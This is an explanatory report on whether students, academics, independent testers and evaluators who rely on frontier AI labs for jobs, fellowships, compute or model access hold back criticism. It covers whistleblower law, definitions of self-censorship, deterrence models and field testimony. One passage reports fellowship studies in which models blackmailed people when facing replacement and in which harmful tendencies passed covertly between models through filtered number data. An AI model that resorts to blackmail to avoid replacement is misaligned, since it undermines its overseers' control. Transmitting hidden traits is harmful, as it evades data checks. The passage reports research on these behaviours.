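# Self-censorship by academics and job seekers who depend on frontier AI labs

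## Who checks frontier AI labs from outside, and what they need from them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Students, professors, freelance testers and specialised non-profit organisations examine these companies' models or conduct from outside, and regulators and journalists draw on what they find. Many of the same people need a job, money, computing power or access to the models they want to examine, all of which a lab can grant or refuse. That need gives them a possible motive for self-censorship, which means holding back a criticism they believe is true and worth making because they fear the consequences.

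There are few frontier AI labs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists the five developers that the research group believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Epoch AI also counts organisations with less computing power as frontier developers if their models compete globally, as those of the leading Chinese labs do. But those five are nearly the only possible employers for someone who wants to train models at the largest scale outside China.

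### Why the labs need checking from outside

The labs hold most of the evidence about their own models, so outsiders have to work from what the labs publish and what the labs let them use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. The count is not exhaustive because it comes from a list that Epoch AI curates by hand. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI concludes that this opacity makes it harder for external researchers to reproduce results, audit development and check safety claims.

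Much of the labs' safety practice also began voluntarily, and in the United States a good deal of it is still voluntary. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. In it, the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The act now requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the act sets no minimum for either. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement in response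 to opposition, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

Congress has not closed the gap in outside oversight of frontier AI labs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, as of mid-September 2026, senators had put forward or announced three AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote. Whether anyone without a stake in a lab's success examines its safety claims therefore depends heavily on outsiders choosing to do so and labs choosing to let them.

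### Four groups of outsiders

Students and early-career researchers do much of the hands-on work in university groups that study AI models. Labs can offer or refuse them internships, fellowships and first permanent jobs. For example, Anthropic's listing for the Fellows Program cohorts that began in May and July 2026 gives a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing per fellow. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work at the company full-time.

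AI researchers also earn more in industry generally than in academia. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In 2021 the top 1% in industry earned $1.94 million, against $392,000 for the top 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars. These figures predate ChatGPT and don't measure pay at frontier labs, because "industry" here means every employer outside higher education. A smaller gain was within reach of far more researchers. On average, those who left academia for good saw their earnings rise 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Young researchers who left for large, long-established firms drove the rise in such moves.

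Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020 and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. A doctoral student's papers therefore also serve as a job application, even if the student doesn't intend it. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford index, reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry, reversing the earlier pattern. A lab job is therefore an attractive option for this group, but not the only one.

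University academics are further along in their careers and many have secure posts, so their most pressing need is often equipment. A lab can give them research grants, early access to a model, or computing credits, which are free or discounted use of a company's models or computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. The ratio between these figures means little, because the first is one person's share and the second is a whole company's supply, much of which serves customers. But nobody with four GPUs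 can train a frontier model, or study the training of one at full scale.

Public funding can partly reduce researchers' dependence on AI companies. The US government's pilot for a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But Allen and Taufer report that the foundation's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. This makes a company's credits more valuable to professors, whose grant applications are now more likely to fail.

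Tenured academics may also want full-time or part-time jobs at the labs. Akcigit and colleagues found that from about 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs, and the true share is higher because their data miss most consulting fees. The labs also recruit outside computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, between May and late July 2026. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning his field's highest prize. Part of the attraction is knowledge that outsiders lack. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, the academics Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use.

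Independent testers, including security researchers, journalists and small auditing groups, examine models that are already on the market, usually without an invitation from the company. Above all, they need an account with the developer. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 were released through an API, the most common form of release. An API lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer sets the price and the terms of use, and can close the account. A tester who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, needs no account and pays only for computing. But the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where outside testing matters most, are not open-weight.

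Third-party evaluators are organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims, generally by arrangement with the lab. They usually need more than an ordinary user account, such as access to a model before its release, internal documents or time with the lab's staff. They get these under agreements that vary from lab to lab. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the small units of text that companies use to measure and charge for the use of a model.

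Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes third-party evaluation organisations as best placed to oversee models, because they don't face the conflicting incentives that a lab's own employees do. That is fair with regard to salaries and shares, but evaluators can have other conflicting incentives. Even METR, which is careful about money, relies on labs for access.

### Direct, indirect and prospective dependence

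Dependence here means needing something that a lab can grant or refuse, and it can arise in more than one way. In direct dependence, the lab itself pays or grants access. Examples include an Anthropic fellow's stipend, a professor's computing credits, METR's free tokens and a tester's account. The lab knows whom it is supporting and can end that support.

A research group can depend on a lab indirectly, through a funder whose wealth comes from shares in that lab. Suppose an early investor in a lab sets up a foundation that pays for research on AI risk. The lab has no say over the grant and may not know it exists, but a fall in the lab's value would shrink the foundation's funds. METR avoids one form of this dependence because it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, who often hold shares in their employer. Few research groups could apply such a strict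 rule to every donor's investments, because they would have to know what each donor owns.

Prospective dependence concerns a job that a person may want later. The researcher has received nothing from the lab yet, so has nothing to declare in a paper's funding statement, and a lab that never makes an offer need not explain why. Prospective and direct dependence often go together. Anthropic, for example, pays its fellows a stipend and asks in its listing for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It does not guarantee offers, but says that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received one.

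One person can have all three. A doctoral student might run experiments on a lab's free credits, work in a research centre that depends on a lab investor's donations, and plan to apply to that lab after graduation. Asking only who paid for the student's last paper would reveal the credits and perhaps the donations, but not the planned application.

### How outsiders differ from employees

Outsiders usually don't work for a lab or own shares in it, so the lab cannot fire them or cancel their equity. They also lack most of the protections that the law gives employees.

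Employees can have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Cases like this shaped the debate about whistleblowing in AI, and the resulting laws and proposals were written with employees in mind.

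California's Senate Bill 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act's transparency rules. The text reproduced by AGORA defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most of a lab's staff. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. That section does not cover contractors, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, and it protects only disclosures of violations of the law. Early drafts of the bill let any contractor or board member qualify as a whistleblower, but the final amendment narrowed the protection to company employees, according to San Francisco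 Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

For everyone else, the act provides little more than a reporting channel. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public. No clause protects outside reporters from retaliation, and it is hard to see how one modelled on employment law would work, since a lab can hurt outsiders by declining to hire them, renew an agreement or reply. Federal law offered AI whistleblowers little more in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals before it.

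An outsider who has signed no agreement with a lab can say in public what an employee might have to clear with a lawyer. But they can lose a fellowship, a grant of credits or an account afterwards, and Senate Bill 53 gives them no remedy. Do outsiders hold back what they say about frontier labs because they need these things, and how does that need affect the scrutiny the labs receive?

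## What counts as self-censorship, and why dependence might cause it

People who never criticise a frontier lab may be afraid of it, agree with it or know too little about it, and their silence looks the same from the outside. Someone censors themselves because of dependence if they withhold a criticism that they believe is true and worth making, and that they would have made if they needed nothing from the lab.

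The useful comparison is between the real evaluator and an imagined version of the same person who knows everything the real one knows but no longer wants anything from the lab. An evaluator who had never needed the lab's cooperation might never have gained access, and so might never have found the flaw.

Philosophers have proposed similar definitions. In *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, Festenstein (2018) says that people self-censor when they withhold something others could have expected them to say, do so because of a power relationship, and still have some choice. The powerful party may not know it has this effect. A clique can intimidate outsiders without its members realising they are a clique, and a lab could likewise silence critics without wanting to.

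Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, uses a narrower definition, under which people censor themselves only if they had a reasonable alternative to silence. This excludes someone who reasonably expects a remark to destroy their career, because they are not choosing freely. The distinction affects how much to blame the silent person, but it matters less for outside scrutiny because the public loses the same criticism either way, so this report uses the term for both cases. Elford also argues that a mistaken fear can still produce a troubling silence. In one example, a student keeps quiet in class after hearing credible but false stories that professors mark down certain political opinions.

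### Other reasons for silence

A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement must stay quiet even after they stop wanting anything from the lab, so under the counterfactual test they are not censoring themselves. Dependence may still have led to the contract, if the tester signed it because they had no other way to get access. Better contract terms would let this tester speak, but they would not help someone who is already allowed to speak and is afraid to.

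Ignorance is probably the most common cause, since outsiders can't criticise what the labs have never shown them.

Many people also sincerely agree with a lab, or think a particular criticism of it is wrong. Agreement is harder to classify when it grows out of need. Elford contrasts an atheist who stays quiet to avoid disapproval with one who has heard atheism condemned so relentlessly that he now accepts the condemnation. Similarly, years of hoping to join a lab may make a researcher find its safety claims more convincing. This bias may do as much damage as fear, but the researcher isn't holding back anything they believe.

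A selection effect can also explain why people who depend on a lab criticize it less. People who already admire a lab are more likely to seek its jobs, money or access, and they would be just as uncritical if they needed nothing from it. A survey could therefore find less criticism among a lab's job applicants than among other researchers even if no applicant was self-censoring.

An agenda effect changes which questions researchers study, rather than what they say about them. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019) describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% at highly processed food. Even if every scientist involved had reported their results honestly, the public would still have learned more about exercise than about processed food. Researchers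 disagree about how common such effects are. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) cites some studies in which ties to industry skewed academic agendas and others that found no significant skew.

Tact is harder to separate from self-censorship. An evaluator may raise a problem privately because that is the quickest way to get it fixed, and would do the same with a company whose goodwill they didn't need. Festenstein treats ordinary tact and bargaining as distinct from self-censorship, unless power imposes them. But an evaluator may also keep quiet to protect access that they use for the public's benefit. That motive is good, but it exists only because the lab might react badly. Elford discusses a similar case, a dinner guest who hides his politics so that other people's hostility won't spoil a friend's birthday, and concludes that his silence is still partly submission.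 The counterfactual test supports the same conclusion about the evaluator, who would have spoken if access had not been at stake.

### Three invented cases

A doctoral student agrees with an open letter that asks a lab to publish its safety tests, but she doesn't sign it because she plans to apply for a job there in the spring. She would have signed if she weren't applying, so she has censored herself, even if the lab's recruiters never read open letters. If she had held back because she found the letter badly argued, that would have been disagreement rather than self-censorship. Signing an open letter can easily provoke this kind of fear, since the letter carries weight only if the names are public. Youn (2013) describes a US Supreme Court case in which signatories argued that disclosing their names exposed them to private retaliation, and that the risk deterred them from political activity.

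A professor has been studying the dangerous medical advice that a company's model sometimes gives. The company grants the professor free computing credits, and the professor switches to making models cheaper to run. This is an agenda effect even if the credits only made a more attractive project possible. It is also self-censorship if the professor dropped the medical work for fear that another embarrassing paper would end the credits.

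Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, applied the same rule to real scientists. In 2003, members of the US Congress attacked research grants from the National Institutes of Health, mostly for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner later surveyed the researchers concerned, and 82 of 162 replied. About half said they now removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from their applications. Another 7% had recast their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Kempner counted a change of topic as self-censorship only if the researcher attributed it to the controversy. The answers rest on memories two to three years old, and Kempner warns that they can't prove the controversy caused the changes. They do show that researchers can report changing their work out of fear even when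 nobody has lost funding.

In the last case, an evaluator cuts a claim from a draft report that makes a lab look bad but rests on thin evidence. Good reviewers cut weak claims, so the cut alone doesn't show self-censorship. We would also need to know whether the evaluator would have cut the same claim from a report on a company whose cooperation they didn't need, or cut an equally weak claim that flattered the lab. The evaluator may not know, and METR has acknowledged a similar difficulty with unflattering claims in its own work.

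Reasons that sound good can conceal double standards like this. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, describe an experiment in which ethics boards more often rejected proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. The difference showed only when matched proposals were compared, and there is rarely a matched report to compare with an evaluator's report on a frontier lab.

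### The argument that dependence weakens scrutiny

The case for worrying about dependence rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders need something that a frontier lab can grant or refuse.
2. They expect that criticising the lab would endanger it.
3. That expectation outweighs their reasons to speak.
4. Other people do not make the criticisms that they withhold.
5. Those criticisms would have made outside scrutiny better.

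If all five conditions hold, dependence makes scrutiny of the labs worse. The easiest part to show is that outsiders need things from labs, but that isn't enough on its own.

Even that part is open to challenge, because outsiders often have alternatives. The labs compete, so a critic of one can apply to another. Some professors have tenure and public grants, and researchers can use open-weight models without a company's permission. These alternatives are more useful to people seeking a job or computing power than to people seeking a particular model before its release, which only its developer can provide. Clark and colleagues also point out that tenure makes professors hard to fire but leaves them exposed to other punishments. According to Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, technology companies can affect a computer scientist's career by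 funding research, hiring doctoral students, controlling datasets, sponsoring conferences and supplying many of the reviewers. Kirkham argues that this power is likely to chill criticism, but doesn't measure whether it does.

Outsiders who need a lab might still see no danger in criticising it. Finding a serious flaw in a model takes the skill that labs recruit for, so a critical paper could help its author get hired. But expecting a penalty is enough to silence people, whether or not labs have in fact penalised critics. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) makes the general point that the mere possibility of losing a job may deter speech.

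Asking people whether they feel at risk can mislead. In Kempner's survey, 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner argues that many felt safe because they had already toned down their applications. By the same logic, a student may feel confident of being hired by a lab because they have never criticised it.

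### How a penalty can deter without being imposed

Whether fear outweighs the reasons to speak depends on more than the size of the penalty. A simple decision rule is to speak if

value of speaking > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose a student thinks that signing a critical letter carries a 5% chance of losing a lab job worth an extra $1 million over their lifetime. The expected cost is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, so the student will sign only if signing is worth more than that to them, and few people value a signature that highly. The letter might be worth far more than that to the public, but the student would bear the whole risk and receive almost none of the benefit. This calculation assumes that the student considers a 5% chance of losing $1 million no worse than a certain loss of $50,000. A student with debts might stay silent even if the chance were much lower than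 5%.

If every student reasons like this, nobody signs and the lab has nobody to punish. A lab may therefore have penalised no one either because the threat silenced every critic or because it doesn't mind criticism. Counting the critics can distinguish the two cases. If many people have criticised a lab and gone on to work there, the fear looks misplaced, but if hardly anyone has, the absence of penalties is only weak evidence that criticism is safe.

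Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model around the same trade-off. An authority, which may be a government or a company, decides how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. Each person has a level of dissent that they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a level of boldness, which is the weight they give to speaking their mind. When every offence carries the same punishment, people whose desired dissent exceeds what the authority tolerates voice all of it if

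boldness × (desired dissent − tolerated dissent) > chance of detection × severity.

In this model, people who are unwilling to risk punishment say only as much as the authority tolerates. An authority can silence any population by tolerating no dissent, watching everything and threatening a punishment too severe for even the boldest person to risk. As long as people believe the threat, the authority never has to carry it out. No lab has that much control over its critics, and the model is theoretical and isn't evidence about any company. But it does show that fear of punishment can keep people silent even when no one is punished.

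Daymude and colleagues also consider punishment that grows with the offence, which leads the harshest critics to soften what they say. Suppose a person's boldness and the severity of punishment both equal 1, the authority tolerates nothing, and the chance of detection equals the strength of the criticism. Criticism of strength *a* then brings a benefit of *a* and an expected punishment of *a*², so the best choice is 0.5. Someone who wants to criticise at strength 0.4 says everything they want to, while someone who wants to reach 0.9 stops at 0.5. A count of silent researchers would not capture what the second person left out, because they still published a criticism.

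The strongest reason to doubt this cost-benefit account is that people may not make such calculations. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, reviews the standard legal account of a chilling effect, in which punishing a few people, or just the risk of punishment, silences many. That account dates from a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who treated chilling effects as a branch of decision theory. Penney cites a large body of experiments in which people did not weigh costs and benefits as the theory assumes, and a review that found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". But much of that research is about criminal law, whose rules people often don't know, while a student usually knows which lab they hope to join. Penney also expects a threat to have more effect the more personal it is.

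Penney's own explanation is that people who are unsure how to behave conform to what they take to be the local norm. A student in a research group where nobody criticises labs might keep quiet without thinking about a job. That student would keep quiet even without needing the lab, so the silence would not count as self-censorship caused by dependence, even if the norm began with older members who did need jobs.

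Some people also speak because someone has tried to intimidate them. About 10% of Kempner's respondents said that the attack had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise their research. But Kempner notes that these researchers took precautions too.

### Why scarce access matters

One person's silence does little harm if somebody else makes the same criticism. Journalists, rival companies, former employees and academics without ties to the lab may all do so. Relying on them is safer when more people know about the problem.

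Suppose that each person who knows of a flaw speaks about it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that someone speaks is 97%. With two people, the chance that someone speaks falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. For two people to be as reliable as the ten, each would have to speak with probability 0.83.

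Ten people, or ten thousand, might notice a flaw in a public chatbot, so someone is likely to report it even if others are afraid to. A flaw that shows up only in a lab's internal documents, or in a model before its release, may be known to two or three outsiders, all of whom need the lab's permission to see it. The same degree of fear does much more damage in that case, because if those few stay silent, the public may never learn of the flaw.

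Fears are unlikely to be independent, though. People in a small field hear the same rumours, and one story about a critic who lost access could frighten them all at once. In the extreme case, where everyone speaks or nobody does, the chance that someone speaks is 30% however many people know. More realistically, suppose the mood is fearful half the time, when each person speaks with probability 0.05, and relaxed the other half, when the probability is 0.55. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one of ten people speaks drops from 97% to 70%. With two people it drops only from 51% to 45%, so shared fear matters more when the group is large enough that someone would otherwise almost certainly speak.

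Silence can also lead to more silence. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for open debate in universities, summarises research on the "spiral of silence", in which a minority view loses support as fewer people are willing to express it. People differ widely in how readily they fall silent, so a few bold critics may keep speaking, but others may not join them. In preliminary simulations by Daymude and colleagues, social influence alone did not let a small, bold minority trigger wider dissent.

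Losing a criticism may not matter much, because it could have been wrong or trivial. More importantly, the relationship that discourages an evaluator from speaking may also give them the information they need to criticize a lab. An evaluator who sees a lab's internal tests and reports nine-tenths of what they find could tell the public more than a critic who speaks freely but hasn't seen the tests. Kirkham, who wants to curb industry's influence, accepts that some research would be impossible without companies. Dependence makes scrutiny worse overall only if what people withhold matters more than what access lets them learn.

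Self-censorship also makes it harder to learn from what people say, even when most of it is honest. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes a study by Luca Braghieri in which concern about social image made public political statements up to 50% less informative. Readers similarly give less weight to outsiders' praise of a lab, because they can't tell who would have said the same thing with nothing at stake.

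### Why silence is hard to observe

A withheld criticism usually leaves no text behind, and the person who withheld it has a reason to hide having done so. Three scientists Kempner approached refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data. Others had removed sensitive words from their grant titles, so nobody could search the public database to find out whether research on sensitive topics had declined. Researchers also can't observe what a professor who received credits would have said without them.

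The available evidence therefore varies greatly in how directly it bears on self-censorship, and four kinds can be ranked:

| Rank | Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-person admission | What someone withheld, and why | Rare; people misremember or misjudge their motives |
| 2 | Second-hand report | That others have seen or heard of people holding back | The motive is a guess, and several reports may repeat one story |
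| 3 | Comparison of funded with unfunded work | That the two differ | Many possible causes besides fear |
| 4 | Existence of a tie | That someone had a motive | Says nothing about what they did |

An admission comes first because only the person concerned knows both the criticism and the reason for dropping it. Admitting self-censorship can also hurt that person, which gives the admission some credibility. Denials of influence deserve less weight because people in interviews may overlook outside pressures on their choice of topic, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns. Researchers' own accounts are scarce even for industries that scholars have studied for decades. *The 'snowball effect'* (2021), on researchers who took money from alcohol companies early in their careers, notes that little is known about why scientists seek industry funding or what it is like to have it.

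Second-hand reports are easier to collect, but also easier to read too much into. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (2018) gathers the opinions of alcohol researchers. One researcher calls the bias from funding "subtle and pervasive", and others worry that industry money influences which questions get studied. The review notes that these are views rather than findings. A professor who says that students are afraid to criticise labs may be right, but can't report what each student would otherwise have said.

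Comparisons of funded with unfunded work have the best statistics of the four. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (2023) describes a well-established "funding effect" across industries, in which industry-sponsored studies more often reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, regardless of the quality of their methods. These comparisons rank below personal testimony on this question because fear is only one possible cause of the effect. A sponsor may also bury bad results, choose a flattering study design or pick researchers who already agree with it. Comparing the same researchers before and after they took the money would at least rule out much of the selection effect.

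A tie to a lab is the easiest evidence of self-censorship to find, but on its own it is also the weakest. A funding statement shows that a professor received credits from a lab, but the professor may have criticised the lab in the same paper.

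## Students and researchers who may want a job at a lab

A student who hopes to work at a frontier lab may start being careful about what they say years before applying, when perhaps no lab knows of them.

### Why a job that nobody has offered could matter

Students and researchers who want a job at a lab have more to lose than they used to. Akcigit and colleagues found that in 2001 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about twice as much as the top 1% in academia, $595,000 against $301,000 in 2015 dollars. By 2021 they earned about five times as much, while average academic salaries had fallen in real terms. Few students will ever earn that much, but most know the gap exists.

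Many safety researchers want lab jobs for other reasons as well. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that some research is much easier to do inside a lab. Privileged access to a company's model helps people who check whether the company's precautions match the model's abilities. It also helps people who build "model organisms", which are deliberate demonstrations of dangerous behaviour used to test safety techniques. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, increasingly needs more computing power. A well-paid job at a bank would not replace this work for someone who believes it could prevent a catastrophe.

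There are also few possible employers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies do a growing share of safety research, and non-profits that have more resources than universities and move faster do much of the rest. Since a critic of one lab can still apply elsewhere, the fear makes most sense for people who want one particular employer, or who think that staff at different labs talk to each other about applicants.

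In a field this small, a recruiter can often ask someone who knows the applicant, and some of these connections begin in graduate school. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), before ChatGPT many labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR, let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time. These academics continued to train graduate students while doing research for the company. A student who wanted to criticise that company would have had to do so in front of a supervisor who was on its payroll and would later write the student's references.

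Safety researchers also hold many of their debates in public, on a few online forums. One is the Effective Altruism Forum. Many safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A commenter on *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, a 2025 post on the forum by a college student, mentions that Anthropic's job advertisements appear on the same site. A recruiter could easily find what an applicant wrote there at 20. Applicants can't tell whether recruiters look, but the possibility may make them cautious.

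### Fellowships with mentors from the labs

A fellowship gives someone who hopes for a job at a lab a working relationship with it. In Anthropic's programme, its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor over four months. More than a third of past fellows later joined the company, so a fellow has good reason to treat those months as a long job interview.

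The projects must fit Anthropic's overall research priorities. Mentors work on overseeing very capable models, resisting attacks, controlling models that misbehave, model organisms, interpretability, security and the welfare of models. None of these areas covers the company's own conduct, such as its lobbying or whether it keeps its safety commitments. This agenda effect is unsurprising, because a company that pays for research will usually choose the topics. But it means that young researchers spend the four months of a project on topics other than the company's conduct.

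Fellows do publish results that make AI models look bad. In one project, they placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies with the ability to send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several labs sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's. In another project, fellows used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies also spread this way, even after fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models started from the same base model. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship.

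Anthropic recruits fellows to write such papers, so we can't learn much from them about how it would treat less welcome criticism, such as an article arguing that the company should not have released a model.

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applicants must supply references. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and a mentor from OpenAI, and the company expects them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. The priority areas are somewhat broader than Anthropic's and include ethics and privacy. Fellows have no access to internal systems, so they learn little about the company that other outsiders don't know, but their mentor's opinion of them could still matter later.

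Neither company's description of its programme mentions a right to review, delay or block a fellow's paper, and both companies want fellows to produce something for others to use. A fellow's contract could still contain such a right. Even without one, a fellow who writes a paper with a mentor will hear the mentor's objections before anyone else reads it. Most of those objections will improve the paper, but some may also make it less critical of the company, and the fellow and mentor may not notice which ones do.

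Fellows at MATS, a programme that no lab runs, depend on a wider range of organisations. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years with more than 100 mentors. Some mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others at the UK government's AI Security Institute or at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field, so a fellow who falls out with a mentor from a lab has other places to go. *Where do MATS alumni go?* notes that the summer 2026 cohort was the first to go through a central review of applications. Before that, each research stream reviewed its own applicants, which probably gave individual mentors, including lab employees, more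 say over who got in.

### What people in the field have reported

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, is the clearest named witness. In July 2026 he told Tiku that just knowing that technology companies are hiring can restrict research agendas and policy recommendations. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said that most people on that floor had some idea of a future at Anthropic in mind. Casper knows these colleagues, so his account is good evidence of what they hope for, but it is weaker evidence that they censor themselves. He did not describe a criticism that any of them had dropped, and that floor may have far more would-be lab employees than most computer science departments.

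Casper had already announced, in May 2026, that he would never work for a Big Tech company. If people believe this promise, they can take both his praise and his criticism of a lab as sincere. But the promise may reduce his influence on policy. He said it was prompted by a friend who works on Capitol Hill, who claimed that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. If the friend is right, a young researcher who wants to influence policy has a second reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

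In *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, a college student suspected that many safety advocates quietly hope to work at Anthropic or another lab and "will not publicly denounce a future employer". The student was a newcomer guessing at other people's motives, and presented the claim as a guess.

Several people who replied thought the silence reflected sincere agreement. One argued that Anthropic's staff are more optimistic than the student about making AI safe, and believe that progress requires experiments on frontier models. Someone who holds both views has little reason to denounce the company. Another, who claimed no inside knowledge, said many people in the movement consider Anthropic less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster, and that quiet research suits them better than protest. A third valued faster medical progress enough to regard companies like Anthropic as a force for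 good. People with these views would be no more critical if the labs stopped hiring. These explanations don't rule out the student's, since some people in the field may sincerely agree with the labs while others hold back criticism.

A participant in a 2024 online discussion among safety researchers said that many newcomers want a lab job and believe that a reputation for criticising a lab's plans or leaders would end their chances. As a result, the participant said, only people who have given up on working at a lab criticise strongly. The same participant said that prominent people in effective altruism had branded groups critical of the labs as "not serious" and untrustworthy, and that doubts about these groups, some of them genuine, grew louder when the groups attacked labs openly.

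The person who answered had direct experience from setting up a project that assesses labs' safety practices. Senior safety researchers had responded to it very positively, though the respondent acknowledged that people who disliked it might not have said so. The respondent also defended much of the criticism of one of the groups in question, but agreed with the main point that people often don't criticise labs publicly because they worry about the effects on themselves, their organisation or their associates. So two people who disagreed about much else had both noticed this reluctance. However, neither named anyone who had kept quiet, and both may have been repeating what they had heard from the same small circle.

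The first participant also thought that people tolerate detailed assessments, such as those that score a lab on ten separate measures, better than challenges to a lab's whole strategy. If that is right, counting critical publications could be misleading, because students might publish plenty of criticism of particular safeguards while saying nothing about whether the lab should be building the system at all.

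The first participant also said they had found it easier to evaluate the labs after spending time in London and Washington, among people with fewer ties to the labs, than in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is a first-hand account, but it concerns criticisms the person had not thought of rather than ones they had held back. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* similarly suggests that people underestimate how far money, power and prestige will change their beliefs and overestimate their influence on others. The commenter points out that not everyone can be a net influencer, because whenever one person influences another, the other is influenced. But a particular student can't tell from this whether they will influence others more than others influence them.

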